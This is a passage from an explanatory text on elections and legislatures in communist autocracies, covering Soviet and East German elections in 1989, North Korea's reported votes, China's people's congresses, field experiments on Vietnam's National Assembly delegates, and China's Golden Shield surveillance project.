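The protection fails when people get a more accurate count. Suppose residents learn that 10% of voters crossed out the candidate's name. They know this was risky, so they can infer that more people wanted to do it. Any sign of dissent is also more striking when the government normally reports 99.9% support. In 1989, Soviet leaders allowed an election that revealed some of this hidden opposition, and East Germans uncovered it in their own country against their government's wishes.

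### The Soviet election of March 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, created a new parliament, the Congress of People's Deputies, to revive the political system and put pressure on officials who resisted his reforms. The Communist Party, trade unions and other official organisations filled 750 of its 2,250 seats. Voters filled the other 1,500 on 26 March 1989, with more than one candidate in most districts. A voter facing two or more names had to mark the ballot, so using a pencil no longer suggested a vote against the official candidate.

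The Wilson Center counts about 300 winners who defeated candidates endorsed by the party. Boris Yeltsin, whom Gorbachev had removed as Moscow's party chief, won his Moscow seat with almost 90% of the vote. In Leningrad the regional party leader, Yuri Solovyov, ran unopposed but lost because more than half the voters crossed out his name.

Solovyov's defeat shows how much the old result had depended on fear. Soviet voters had been able to reject a sole candidate since 1937, but this was the first time large numbers of them expected others to do the same. Opponents of the party in Leningrad also learned from the published result that they were a majority.

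The party kept control at first. Nearly nine in ten members of the new Congress belonged to it, and most had no wish to end its rule. But Soviet television broadcast the first session live, and millions watched deputies criticise the leadership. The Soviet Union broke up less than three years later. Economic decline and nationalism contributed at least as much as the election, but the election gave leaders such as Yeltsin a popular mandate that Gorbachev lacked, because the Congress, rather than voters, had elected him president.

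### East Germans count the votes

East Germany held local elections on 7 May 1989. Voters approved a joint list of candidates from the ruling party and its allies. Most folded the ballot paper without marking it and put it in the box, so people called voting "folding". To vote against the list, a voter had to cross out every name.

The law allowed citizens to watch the count. Opposition groups, many of which met in Protestant churches, sent observers to polling stations in Berlin and other cities and added up the counts they observed. Egon Krenz, the head of the electoral commission, then announced that 98.85% had voted for the list.

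In the Berlin district of Weissensee, observers covered nearly every polling station and counted about twice as many votes against the list as the authorities reported for the whole district. This was strong evidence of fraud, because any votes at the stations they missed could only have added to their count.

Their counts also suggested that the government's list had won easily. In many of the places they watched, perhaps a tenth of voters or fewer opposed it, though an open contest would presumably have gone very differently. The officials had therefore committed fraud to enlarge an already large majority, probably because their superiors expected nearly 99%. A local party secretary who reported 90% would have had to explain why.

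Activists filed criminal complaints and began protesting in Berlin on the seventh of each month. The police broke up the protests, which were small at first. By autumn, tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary and huge crowds were marching in Leipzig. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. The election contributed to this by giving scattered opposition groups a shared task and fraud they could prove, though Gorbachev's unwillingness to send troops was probably more important. After reunification, German courts convicted several officials of election fraud, including Hans Modrow, the former party chief in Dresden.

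### North Korea reports some votes against

North Korea still holds Soviet-style elections. Before the 2019 vote, the German broadcaster DW reported that voting was compulsory and that citizens could in theory cross out the candidate's name, though nobody was known to do so.

In August 2023 North Korea changed its election law. According to *Elections in North Korea*, an online encyclopedia article, two people could now compete for the nomination in some districts, but officials would vet them both and only one name would appear on the final ballot. After local elections that November, state media reported that 99.91% of voters had supported the candidates for provincial assemblies and 99.87% those for city and county assemblies. The Taipei Times (2023) quoted an official in Seoul as saying that North Korea had not mentioned dissenting votes in local elections since the 1960s.

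Reuters' *North Korea cites rare dissent in elections even as 99% back candidates* (2023) reported that analysts thought North Korea's government wanted to look like a normal society. The South Korean government thought the election changes were more about control at home. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *North Korea's Updated Local 'Elections'* notes that officials checked residence records more closely and restricted travel around the vote. An election is a good time to check residence because everyone has to appear where they are registered.

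North Korea held a national election on 15 March 2026, shortly after a congress of the ruling Workers' Party. The election had been expected in 2024. AFP's *North Korea election sees 99.99% turnout* (2026) called the assembly a "rubber-stamp legislature". Kim Jong Un went to a coal mine and voted for its manager. State media reported that 0.07% of voters had rejected the candidates and that 0.00003% had abstained. In a country of about 26 million people, this would mean more than 10,000 people voted against the candidates and fewer than ten abstained.

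These figures are hard to take literally, but publishing them may help the government. A result of 99.93% looks slightly more believable than 100%, and anyone who opposes Kim may conclude from it that almost nobody else does.

The new assembly revised the constitution that same month. The government did not publish the full text until November, when Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*, reported that the changes strengthened Kim's authority. Foreign historians could not read the Soviet government's files on the 1937 election until about half a century later. North Korea's files remain closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether local officials counted the 0.07% or someone in Pyongyang chose it.

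## China's people's congresses

China also held Soviet-style elections in the 1950s and early 1960s. The legislatures, called people's congresses, stopped meeting in 1966, when Mao Zedong began the Cultural Revolution, an attack on most of the country's institutions. After Mao died in 1976, his successors revived the congresses under a new election law. Voters in counties and townships now have a secret ballot with more names than seats, and they can nominate candidates themselves. Opposition parties remain illegal.

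China is a useful test of the idea that rulers keep legislatures for information. Deputies in its people's congresses have never brought down a government, but they pass many local complaints to officials.

### Five levels of congress

The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's national parliament. Provinces, municipalities (which in China contain several counties), counties and townships also have congresses. Voters elect only the county and township deputies. County deputies then elect the municipal congress, municipal deputies elect the provincial congress, and provincial deputies elect most of the NPC. Each congress serves for five years.

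A new round of local elections began in 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Direct elections of county-, township-level lawmakers underway orderly in China* (2026) that more than one billion voters are to choose over 2.6 million deputies. On 6 November, Beijing residents voted at 13,054 polling stations for 4,898 district and 11,137 township deputies. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping, the party leader and president, voted in person, while his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had a staff member vote on his behalf.

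The figure of 2.6 million is the number of seats, and many deputies hold more than one. Manion (2013), in *Authoritarian Parochialism*, found that 55% of the county deputies she surveyed also sat in another congress.

The NPC has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets for about a week each March. A Standing Committee of about 170 members passes most laws during the rest of the year.

### How the party screens candidates

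The party or any ten voters can nominate a candidate for a local congress. An election committee led by the party then decides which nominees appear on the ballot. The NPC Standing Committee's *Provisions* on direct elections (1983) require such a committee in every county and township. The law requires at least a third more candidates than seats but does not let candidates campaign as they would in a democracy.

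Manion's figures for the elections of 2001–2003 show how the screening works. In townships, voters put forward 70% of the nominees, 60% of the candidates on the ballot and 53% of the winners. In counties, the figures were 77%, 71% and 56%. A party nominee in a township was therefore about 1.6 times as likely as a voter nominee to reach the ballot. The real gap may be larger, since local officials probably arranged some of the nominations recorded as coming from voters.

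Manion's book *Information for Autocrats* argues that a committee has reasons not to keep every voter nominee off the ballot, although it could. An election is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes, and a winner needs more than half of the votes cast. Voters who dislike all the names can spoil their ballots or write in someone else. A failed election has to be held again, which is expensive and embarrassing for local officials.

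Such failures are rare. Between 1% and 2% of township and county elections failed in 2001 and 2006, and write-in candidates won 0.4% of township seats in 2001. Manion infers that the committees avoid these failures by approving some popular nominees. Voter nominees in her sample were more likely than party nominees to have lived in their districts for a long time. The failure rate would also be low if most voters didn't care who won, but that would make it harder to explain why the committees approve so many of the voters' choices.

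Party leaders in Beijing still want firm control of the process. In March 2026 Shi Taifeng, who runs the party's personnel department, told officials preparing for this round of elections to strengthen party leadership at every stage, according to Xinhua's *Meeting stresses Party's leadership in grassroots legislator elections* (2026).

### Independent candidates

A few people have used the nomination rules to run without official approval. Yao Lifa, who worked in a school in Hubei province, won a seat in 1998 as a write-in candidate after more than ten years of trying. Xu Zhiyong, a law lecturer, won one in a Beijing district in 2003.

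In 2011, many more people announced on social media that they would run. An NPC official responded that the law did not recognise "independent candidates", although it lets voters nominate whom they like. Police detained Liu Ping, a former steelworker in Jiangxi province, when she tried to stand. In 2014, after she joined protests demanding that officials disclose their wealth, a court sentenced her to six and a half years in prison. Xu received fourteen years for subversion in 2023.

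In October 2021 fourteen people in Beijing, including the wives of two human-rights lawyers, announced that they were running together. They withdrew about two weeks later, citing pressure from the authorities.

The committees do accept other kinds of outsiders. Cabestan (2006) noted that all sorts of people, including private entrepreneurs, had won seats in local congresses. The party seems to tolerate candidates it did not choose as long as they do not organise or campaign against it.

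### From agents to advocates

In Mao's time, deputies were expected to represent the government to the people, and those who did otherwise risked severe punishment. Kevin O'Brien's *Agents and Remonstrators* (1994) examines how this changed, drawing on 39 interviews he carried out in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Deputies still saw themselves mainly as agents who explained official policy. But some had also become what O'Brien called remonstrators. They took local complaints to officials and criticised mistakes, without questioning the officials' right to govern.

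Manion later interviewed 65 deputies, officials and scholars and surveyed 5,130 deputies from 49 congresses in three provinces. Half of the surveyed deputies chose solving practical problems for the public as the most important of several duties, while fewer than 2% chose explaining official policy. She suggests that O'Brien's interviews came too early to capture the effects of a 1992 law on deputies' duties.

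She also asked deputies to pick the view closest to their own on whom they should follow. About 60% said they should side with most of their constituents, because constituents know their own interests best. Another 23% said they should obey the party, and 17% said they should use their own judgement.

These answers probably overstate deputies' independence from the party. Only about 4,000 of the 5,130 answered the question that made them choose. When they could agree with more than one statement, 92% at least basically agreed with siding with constituents, and 64% with obeying the party because it knows constituents' interests best. Most deputies apparently see no conflict between the two, perhaps because the problems they work on seldom create one.

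### Roads, water and pollution

Manion asked deputies how many people had contacted them and how often they had been able to do something about it. The table gives yearly averages for deputies who sat in only one congress.

| Congress | People per deputy | Problems acted on | Requests for help met | Problems acted on per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Township | 726 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| County | 2,742 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
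| Municipal | 11,203 | 22.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Municipal deputies acted on more problems in total, but township deputies did far more for each person they represented. This could be because voters elect township deputies directly, or because people are more likely to know a deputy who lives nearby. Deputies reported these figures themselves. To check them, Manion surveyed residents of some of the townships, and their answers about how often they contacted deputies roughly matched the deputies' reports.

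Infrastructure, especially roads, was the most common complaint, accounting for 26% of the problems that township deputies mentioned and 19% of those that county deputies mentioned. Pollution and energy came to 11% and 8%. Problems with local officials made up only 3.5% and 4.8%, and land disputes less than 4% at both levels, although both are common causes of protest in China. People may not think a deputy can help with these grievances, or deputies may prefer not to mention them in a survey.

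Deputies do most of this work outside congress meetings. In 1999 Manion sat in on a discussion among 17 township deputies, who raised a proposal or criticism roughly every two minutes of their speaking time. One complained that his village had spent days looking for someone in the township government to help it build a bridge. A formal motion is harder to raise, since it needs at least ten signatures and the congress's leaders must put it on the agenda. About 20% of motions reached the agenda. Half of the deputies with a motion on the agenda said the government had dealt with the issue successfully.

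### Why officials listen

Local congresses cannot make a government build a road, and voters cannot remove the officials who decide whether to build it. In *Information for Autocrats*, Manion argues that officials respond to deputies' requests because they fear unrest. Under the party's personnel system, local officials answer to superiors who care whether the area is calm. A deputy who reports anger over a polluted river lets officials act before residents block a road in protest.

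They have had reason to worry. Official counts of public disturbances rose from about 8,700 a year in the early 1990s to about 87,000 in 2005, and scholars estimate that there were between 180,000 and 230,000 in 2010. This rise could mean that the congresses do a poor job of preventing protest, though there might have been even more without them.

Most of the information in this account goes to local governments rather than to the national leaders. The leaders benefit because local officials can fix problems early, and the leaders may also learn which officials ignore complaints. This differs from the usual version of the theory, in which a dictator uses a parliament to find out what the people think.

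### Representation within limits

National deputies raise everyday problems too. Truex, in *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), calls the system "representation within bounds". The party encourages NPC deputies to pass on what their constituents need, but only on issues that are not politically sensitive. This lets the party deal with grievances without giving activists a platform.

One of Truex's examples is a deputy from Hubei named Zhou, who proposed free schooling for rural children. Two years later, an amended law guaranteed them nine years of it. State media celebrated him, some people nicknamed him "cannon mouth Zhou", and *Making Autocracy Work* reports that he rose to a senior post in his province's congress. It is unclear whether the government changed the law because of Zhou or was already planning to, but his career suggests that a deputy can gain from being outspoken about schools.

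Changhao Wei, a Yale researcher who runs the website NPC Observer, described a similar limit in Table.Briefings' interview *Changhao Wei* (2025). He said that deputies can represent people on the environment, health care, housing and transport, but not on political rights.

These limits weaken the case that the congresses solve the dictator's information problem. A leader can learn from deputies that farmers want better roads, and fixing the roads may make a movement against the party less likely. But the leader can't learn from deputies how many farmers would join such a movement, and so still knows little about what matters most to the regime's survival.

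### What a seat is worth to a company

The NPC also gives its members benefits they could lose. More than 500 deputies in the 2008–2012 congress, roughly one in six, were chief executives. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*, estimated how much their companies gained from the seat.

A simple comparison with other companies would be misleading, because successful companies are more likely to have a chief executive in parliament in the first place. Truex therefore used entropy balancing, which gives some of the comparison companies more weight than others so that the two groups look alike. Suppose 60% of deputies' companies are large, compared with 20 out of 100 other companies. Counting each of the 20 large companies as three and each of the 80 small ones as half gives totals of 60 and 40, so the weighted group is also 60% large. Truex matched the groups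 in this way on several financial characteristics from before the congress began.

He then looked at how each company's results changed. If profit margins rose from 10% to 15% at deputies' companies and from 10% to 11.5% in the weighted comparison group, the estimated gain from the seat would be 3.5 percentage points.

A seat was worth an extra 1.5 percentage points in returns and 3 to 4 points in operating profit margin in a given year. For a company with sales of 1 billion yuan, that margin would mean another 30 to 40 million yuan in operating profit. Truex found that the gains came mainly from the reputation a seat gives a company, and not necessarily from influence over policy. A bank or a local official may assume that a deputy's company has powerful friends.

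The matching controls for differences that show up in company accounts, but not for everything that might lead the party to choose one executive over another. If the party picked executives whose political connections were already improving, their companies might have done better even without the seat.

If the estimate is about right, the party can reward business people at very little cost to the treasury. A seat in the NPC would also be worth much less if the party fell. Both points support the idea that legislatures buy loyalty, although these executives were unlikely to rebel anyway. *Information for Autocrats* argues that co-optation does not fit the Chinese case very well. That may be true of the local congresses that Manion studied, where a typical deputy spends the year taking complaints about roads to the government.

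### Ministries that argue through deputies

Some demands that reach the NPC come from inside the government. For *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature*, Lü, Liu and Li (2020) collected education bills and proposals submitted between 1983 and 2007 by members of China's two national assemblies, the NPC and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets at the same time.

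Lü and colleagues argue that government agencies recruit deputies to push for the policies they want, and that the deputies become "proxy fighters" for leaders who disagree. An education ministry that wants more money, for instance, could get deputies from several provinces to ask for it. They identified such coalitions in the deputies' proposals and found that coalition building intensified before new education laws.

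This gives the congress a use that has little to do with voters. Autocrats leave many decisions to officials, who often disagree, and an agency can use a public proposal to show that others support its side. But this also makes deputies' proposals a less reliable guide to public opinion, because ten requests for school funding may have come from ten provinces or from one ministry.

### A parliament that has never voted no

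Wei points out that the full NPC has never rejected a law, report or appointment put before it. Truex himself told NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes relations with China, that he wouldn't call the annual session a forum for debate. About 3,000 people have eight days to get through some 100 decisions. The Diplomat (2023) described the session's role as "mostly decorative".

The party also decides the important questions beforehand. Its Central Committee proposes constitutional amendments and picks the nominees for top state posts. At lower levels, Manion found that congresses typically approve what party committees and governments have already decided. One provincial deputy told her that the congress could review the official budget but not the more important spending outside it.

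The voting record leaves out bills that never reach a vote. NPC Observer (2018) summarised research by Truex which found that 48% of laws missed the deadline in the legislature's own plans, and that about 12% took more than ten years to pass. Truex argues that bills stall when members of the ruling coalition disagree and move again when something draws the public's attention. One of his cases was the Food Safety Law, which passed in 2009, a few months after contaminated milk powder made about 300,000 children ill.

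Bills also change before they become law. Yang, Yu and Liu compared 133 bills with the laws they became between 2008 and 2023, and measured how much editing it would take to turn one text into the other. Bills changed more when the party or the public paid attention to the issue, and less when responsibility was split among many agencies. Because the measure counts words, changing "may" to "must" counts as a small edit, even though it can matter more than rewriting a page.

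All of this is consistent with the sceptics' view that the party leadership is in charge. Agencies can delay a bill and legislators can amend it because party leaders are undecided or do not much care. When they have cared, the congress has approved whatever they wanted.

### The end of presidential term limits

China's constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. On 11 March 2018 the NPC removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. The presidency is the least powerful of Xi's three main posts. The other two, leader of the party and head of its military commission, had no legal term limit. But his two predecessors had each given up the party leadership after about two full terms, and many people took the presidential limit as a sign that Xi would do the same.

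Xi began a third term as party leader in October 2022 and, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, filled the top leadership with allies. The NPC gave him a third term as president the following March, by 2,952 votes to none.

In Mexico, the ban on re-election helped restrain presidents because politicians agreed that breaking it would justify resistance. China's term limit was also clear and public, but it did not protect Xi's colleagues. By 2018 his anti-corruption campaign had removed several powerful rivals, so those who might have defended the limit were gone or afraid. This fits Boix and Svolik's argument that rules bind a ruler only while allies can credibly threaten him.

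Deng Xiaoping had governed without holding the top state post, and Xi could likewise have let someone else be president while he kept real power as party leader. Instead he had the constitution changed, which made almost 3,000 prominent people endorse his plan to stay. Anyone in the party who objected could see how few others were willing to object, even on a written ballot.

### What Xi can still learn from deputies

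Voting in the NPC used to give leaders some idea of what the elite thought. In 1992 about a third of deputies did not support the Three Gorges Dam. Under Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012, the share of deputies approving the annual reports of the highest court and the chief prosecutor's office once fell to about 80%. Wei explains that deputies were unhappy with the justice system. Such protest votes have become less common, partly, he thinks, because the authorities now select deputies more for political loyalty.

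A leader learns very little from the approval of loyal deputies, just as Soviet leaders learned very little from elections won with 99% of the vote. The sessions have also become less open to the public. In 2024 the government ended the premier's annual news conference after three decades, according to SinoInsider's *Analyzing the scrapping of the premier press conference*.

It is less clear that deputies have stopped passing on everyday complaints. The best evidence that they used to pass them on comes from before Xi's rule. Manion published her survey results in April 2013, five months after Xi became party leader. Truex's company data end in 2012, and the education proposals end in 2007. Xi may need deputies' reports less than his predecessors did, since digital surveillance lets the state watch citizens directly.

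Citizens can still influence some national rules without going through a deputy. Wei describes a 2024 challenge to a local rule that denied a minimum income to anyone with a criminal record. The Standing Committee found that the rule violated the constitution. The public can also comment on draft laws, but this does not always reveal a problem in time. In June 2025, the Standing Committee passed a provision for sealing the records of people caught using drugs. NPC Observer followed the public backlash, which spread online only months later and forced the legislature to respond. Legislators either had not heard how strongly people would object, or had heard and passed the provision anyway.

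## Vietnam's National Assembly: experiments on delegates

Most of the evidence on Chinese deputies comes from surveys and official records, which make it hard to tell cause from effect. In Vietnam, another one-party communist state, researchers have run experiments on members of the National Assembly. They changed what some delegates knew, or how visible they were to the public, and compared these delegates with the rest.

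The National Assembly has about 500 delegates, who serve for five years and usually meet twice a year. Voters elect them directly, and there are more candidates than seats. The 2016 election had 869 candidates in 184 districts, only 11 of whom had nominated themselves (Malesky, Todd and Tran 2022, *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*).

### Who runs against whom

Party, state and military bodies in Hanoi nominate some candidates and send them to run in the provinces, including places they have never visited. Provincial election boards nominate nearly all the others. Malesky and Schuler (2010), in *Nodding or Needling*, report 165 central nominees and 711 local ones in 2007.

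The provincial boards also decide who runs in which district. Officials in Hanoi expect central nominees to win, since many are already slated for senior posts in the assembly. Malesky and Schuler rated the strength of each candidate's opponents on an 11-point scale. The opponents' average rating was about 1.7 for top leaders such as the prime minister, 3.5 for other central nominees, and close to 5 for local nominees.

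Some central nominees still lose, including 12 in 2007 and 15 in 2016. A weak win can also embarrass leaders, because newspapers print their vote shares. One official made a newspaper correct a misprint that had given him 68.32% instead of 86.32%.

### Questioning ministers on television

Near the end of each session, delegates question ministers in public. State television has broadcast these query sessions since the 1990s. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran 2012) describes one in which a delegate asked what customers could do when phone companies overcharged them. The minister had no information on the problem and asked other delegates to send him details.

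Malesky and Schuler collected all 776 questions that delegates asked in four sessions between 2007 and 2009. Only 162 of the 493 delegates asked any, and 31% of the questions criticised a minister, a ministry or the government. The table gives their estimates for four kinds of delegate, after adjusting for differences such as age, career and province. Delegates who asked nothing count as zero in the last column.

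| Delegate | Number | Questions asked | Share of questions that were critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local nominee, full-time | 67 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Local nominee, part-time | 273 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central nominee, full-time | 73 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Central nominee, part-time | 80 | 0.9 | 10% |

The full-time local delegates run offices in their provinces and receive petitions there, so they hear more complaints than other delegates. Their careers also depend less on Hanoi than those of the full-time central nominees, who were the least critical group.

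Delegates who had won narrowly were more critical too. For each extra percentage point of the vote a delegate won, the share of their questions that were critical was about 0.3 points lower. That would mean a gap of nine points between a delegate elected with 60% and one elected with 90%. But this link disappeared when four journalists rated how harsh the questions were. Malesky and Schuler suggest that delegates in close races may criticise ministers partly as a performance for voters. Another possible explanation is that election boards give outspoken people harder races.

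Most delegates stay silent, and Vietnamese call them "nodding delegates". The leadership can rely on their votes when it cares about the outcome. In 2008 many delegates criticised a plan to merge a neighbouring province into Hanoi, but the silent ones voted it through.

### Putting delegates' records online

Before 2010, citizens had to search through transcripts of 200 pages or more to find out what a particular delegate had said in the assembly. Television showed highlights, but the authorities told journalists every week which stories they could not cover, and these sometimes included query sessions.

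Malesky, Schuler and Tran worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to make this much easier. They left out Politburo members and randomly chose 144 of the other 462 delegates. They made sure the chosen group and the remaining 318 had similar proportions of central nominees, full-time delegates, people past retirement age and frequent questioners.

From January 2010, the newspaper gave each chosen delegate a web page with a photograph and biography. When the assembly met in May, the newspaper sent each of them a letter saying that a large audience was following the page. It then posted their speeches and questions every day, with a scorecard comparing them with other delegates. The pages drew 1.3 million views in the first four months.

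The researchers counted each delegate's questions to ministers and speeches in debates on bills, and calculated the share of questions that were critical. They compared how much each group's questioning had changed since the previous session, as Truex did with Chinese companies' profits. They did not have transcripts of all the earlier debates on bills, so they compared the two groups' speeches only within the 2010 session.

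On average, the pages made no measurable difference. Some delegates asked more questions and others asked fewer. The pattern depended on how many people in a delegate's province had the internet and could therefore easily read the page. In the fullest version of the analysis, the estimated effect on the number of questions was

0.27 − 0.18 × internet subscriptions per 100 residents.

With one subscription per 100 residents, the effect is +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. With eight subscriptions, roughly the level in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, the effect is −1.17, and the share of questions that are critical falls by about 12 percentage points. In the same well-connected places, delegates with pages gave about 0.6 more speeches on bills. Debates on bills are safer because a delegate can improve a food-safety law without embarrassing a minister.

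The estimate for the big cities is less secure than the estimate of the average effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign internet access. They acknowledge that leaders of provinces with more internet access are more likely to win promotion to Hanoi, so these leaders may have more to lose and may keep their delegates quiet. The estimated drop of more than one question is also very large, given that the average delegate asked only 0.37. When the researchers used the average of all earlier sessions as the baseline, the effect in the big cities shrank to around half a question. In *Sunshine works*, a World Bank comment on the paper, Anderson takes a more favourable view of publicity.

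### What publicity did to careers

Only 166 of the delegates in the study were on the ballot again in 2011. Having a page lowered the chance of renomination by 9.5 percentage points. If the pages had made no difference, a gap this large would have appeared by chance 5 to 10 percent of the time.

Among re-elected delegates without pages, each question asked in the 2010 session was associated with a vote share almost five points higher. Re-elected delegates with pages had no such advantage. Delegates with pages who had asked more questions were also more likely to face a difficult district and less likely to receive a senior post. Voters do not seem to have caused this, because turnout and spoiled ballots were much the same whether or not a delegate had a page. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment because delegates chose how many questions to ask.

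If the researchers are right, publicity can silence the delegates whom the ruler most needs to hear. A party leader may want to know that farmers in the Mekong Delta are angry about rice prices, but may not want each farmer to know how many others are angry. Foreign donors who pay for parliamentary websites in autocracies may therefore make delegates more cautious. Some delegates may have kept criticizing in private, which the experiment could not measure.

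### Telling delegates what people think

In a second experiment, Todd, Malesky and colleagues sent some delegates the results of opinion surveys from their own provinces before the assembly debated an education law in 2018. They report the experiment in *Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes* (2021) and give the details in an earlier draft with a nearly identical title (Malesky, Todd and colleagues, 2019).

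A state university mailed two groups of these delegates a sheet with five percentages. One group's sheets showed what citizens thought of local schools, and the other's showed the views of firms. A third group received no sheet, but all three groups had the party's own goals for the law. Because delegates from the same province might share their sheets, the researchers sent sheets to all the delegates in some provinces, half in others and none in the rest.

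| | No sheet | Citizens' views | Firms' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 181 | 143 | 146 |
| Felt prepared to debate | 48% | 71% | 58% |
| Spoke at least once | 41% | 51% | 46% |
| Mentioned their own province | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The 23-point gain in feeling prepared overstates the effect of citizens' views. On the same questionnaire, delegates who received either kind of sheet also felt about 14 points more prepared for two farming laws, although the sheets did not mention farming. Apparently, getting any official-looking mail before a survey made them answer more confidently. Allowing for this leaves an effect of about nine points. In addition, more than a third of delegates gave no usable answer.

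The gain in speaking was ten points, most of it in the televised session with the education minister. Malesky, Todd and colleagues conclude that delegates respond to citizens but not to firms. The evidence in the table is weaker than they suggest, because the share of delegates who spoke differed by only five points between the two groups with sheets, which could easily be chance.

The effects were larger when more delegates from a province had the same sheet about citizens. Perhaps delegates feel safer raising a complaint when colleagues can back them up, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

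### Voters or party leaders?

Delegates might pass on citizens' views because they want votes or because the party has told them to. Malesky, Todd and Tran (2022) tested these two reasons using a debate on the labour code in May 2019. Again, some delegates received citizens' views and others received firms' views. This time, half of the covering letters mentioned the competitive election due in 2021, and the other half mentioned an official resolution that delegates should reflect their constituents' wishes.

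Only the election reminder made much difference. Delegates who received this reminder along with citizens' views were 15 percentage points more likely to speak than the comparison group and 13 points more likely to criticise changes that would hurt workers. The final law was also 8 points more likely to reflect their suggestions. Reminding delegates of the official resolution had almost no effect.

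Delegates with safer seats reacted more strongly. The effect on speaking was 22 points for delegates from uncompetitive districts and 4 points for the rest. It was also larger for central nominees. Malesky and colleagues suggest that these delegates worried about winning by too little, because party leaders use vote shares to decide whom to promote. They had not planned to test this idea and call the evidence tentative.

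The researchers also left questions about trade unions off the sheets because the subject was too sensitive. Like the Chinese deputies who lobby for roads and schools, these delegates spoke for the public on matters the party was willing to discuss.

### The more a ruler arranges an election, the less it reveals

Party leaders can use vote shares to learn who is popular only if they give voters a real choice. A secret ballot with several names can reveal opinions that people misrepresent in public, but it can also produce results the leaders do not want.

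Suppose the leaders think an official is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. In an open race, a popular official wins 90% of the time and an unpopular one 40% of the time. After a defeat, the probability that the official is unpopular is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86.

The leaders have learned a lot, but 35% of such officials will lose. If the leaders instead arrange weak opponents, so that a popular official wins 99% of the time and an unpopular one 95%, only 3% will lose. But a victory then raises the probability that the official is popular only from 50% to 51%.

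Malesky and Schuler give examples close to both extremes. In Cuba's 2008 election each seat had one candidate, and every candidate received at least 84% of the vote. In 1989 Poland's communists let the opposition movement Solidarity compete freely for the Senate, and it won 99% of the seats.

Vietnam's leaders protect themselves in elections but allow more competition among local officials, so they can learn something about those officials without risking their own positions. But local results can be hard to interpret. All 12 central nominees who lost in 2007 were running in provinces that paid more into the national budget than they received. Voters there may have disliked candidates from Hanoi, or provincial leaders may have felt independent enough to run strong opponents against them.

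### Why does the party keep the assembly?

Researchers could randomly choose which delegates got a web page, so they could measure how delegates react to publicity. Experiments can also show how delegates react to information, but not why the party keeps the assembly, because nobody can randomly assign parliaments to dictatorships.

The results fit several explanations. Delegates were apparently rewarded for asking questions, which suggests that someone in the regime values them doing so. But provincial boards handled most of the nominations, so the reward may reflect the boards' wishes more than those of the national leaders. Malesky and colleagues see the query sessions as a limited form of power-sharing, because delegates can embarrass ministers and so have some influence over the government. The assembly may also make the party more popular. In survey experiments by Paul Schuler, reminding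 citizens of the assembly's role increased their support for the party and made them less likely to protest.

The assembly has occasionally done more than ask questions. In June 2010, during the session with the web pages, only 38% of delegates supported the prime minister's plan for a $56 billion high-speed railway, so it failed. In November 2024 the assembly approved a $67 billion version by a large majority. Vietnam was much richer by then, so the change does not necessarily mean delegates had become more obedient.

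To Lam, a former minister of public security, became party leader in August 2024 and has gathered more power than his recent predecessors did. In June 2025 every delegate present voted for constitutional amendments that abolished a level of local government, and the assembly merged the 63 provinces into 34. Vietnam elected a new assembly on 15 March 2026.

The experiments took place under earlier leaders, when delegates from provinces that depended less on Hanoi's money were among the most critical. If Lam controls the new provincial leaders more closely, fewer delegates may be willing to criticize. But the merged provinces are also larger and may be harder for Hanoi to ignore.

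## Digital surveillance in China: learning about citizens without institutions

Deputies in China and Vietnam pass on complaints about roads, schools and wages, but they cannot tell party leaders which citizens would join a revolt. China's police have spent more than twenty years building systems to find those citizens directly. A ruler who can do that has less reason to buy the goodwill of the whole population, and may also have less use for a legislature.

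### Why a ruler might buy off everyone

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) divides a dictator's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A protest succeeds only if both groups take part, so the ruler can prevent a successful one by arresting the radicals or keeping the moderates content. But both groups hide their opinions out of fear, so the police cannot tell radicals from moderates.

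Indiscriminate arrests would anger many people who had done nothing. Bribing the radicals is also difficult because they cost more to win over than moderates, the ruler might stop paying once the danger had passed, and the radicals might take the money and protest anyway. Xu argues that rulers therefore rely on welfare and public services for everyone. These may not win over the radicals, but they can keep enough moderates from protesting.

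Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented people, 20 of whom are radicals. Welfare generous enough to satisfy the moderates costs 300, and each arrest costs 1. Without any information, the police would have to arrest all 1,000 to be sure of catching the 20, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance improves their guesses until half of the people they arrest are radicals, they need only 40 arrests, and the ruler can save 260 by replacing welfare with arrests. With these numbers, arrests are cheaper than welfare once more than one in 15 of the people arrested is a radical.

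Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not live on oil or mineral income, which leaves out states such as Kuwait.

### The Golden Shield Project

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998. Its first phase, finished in 2005, linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, in three waves that took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

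Some of the roughly 2,800 counties in the data got these systems before others, so Xu could compare how spending and arrests changed in counties with and without them.

Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties that had completed the first phase. The higher estimate comes from comparing each county with its own past. The lower one adjusts for the previous year's spending, in case counties that already spent heavily on security got the system first. According to Xu, the true effect probably lies between the two.

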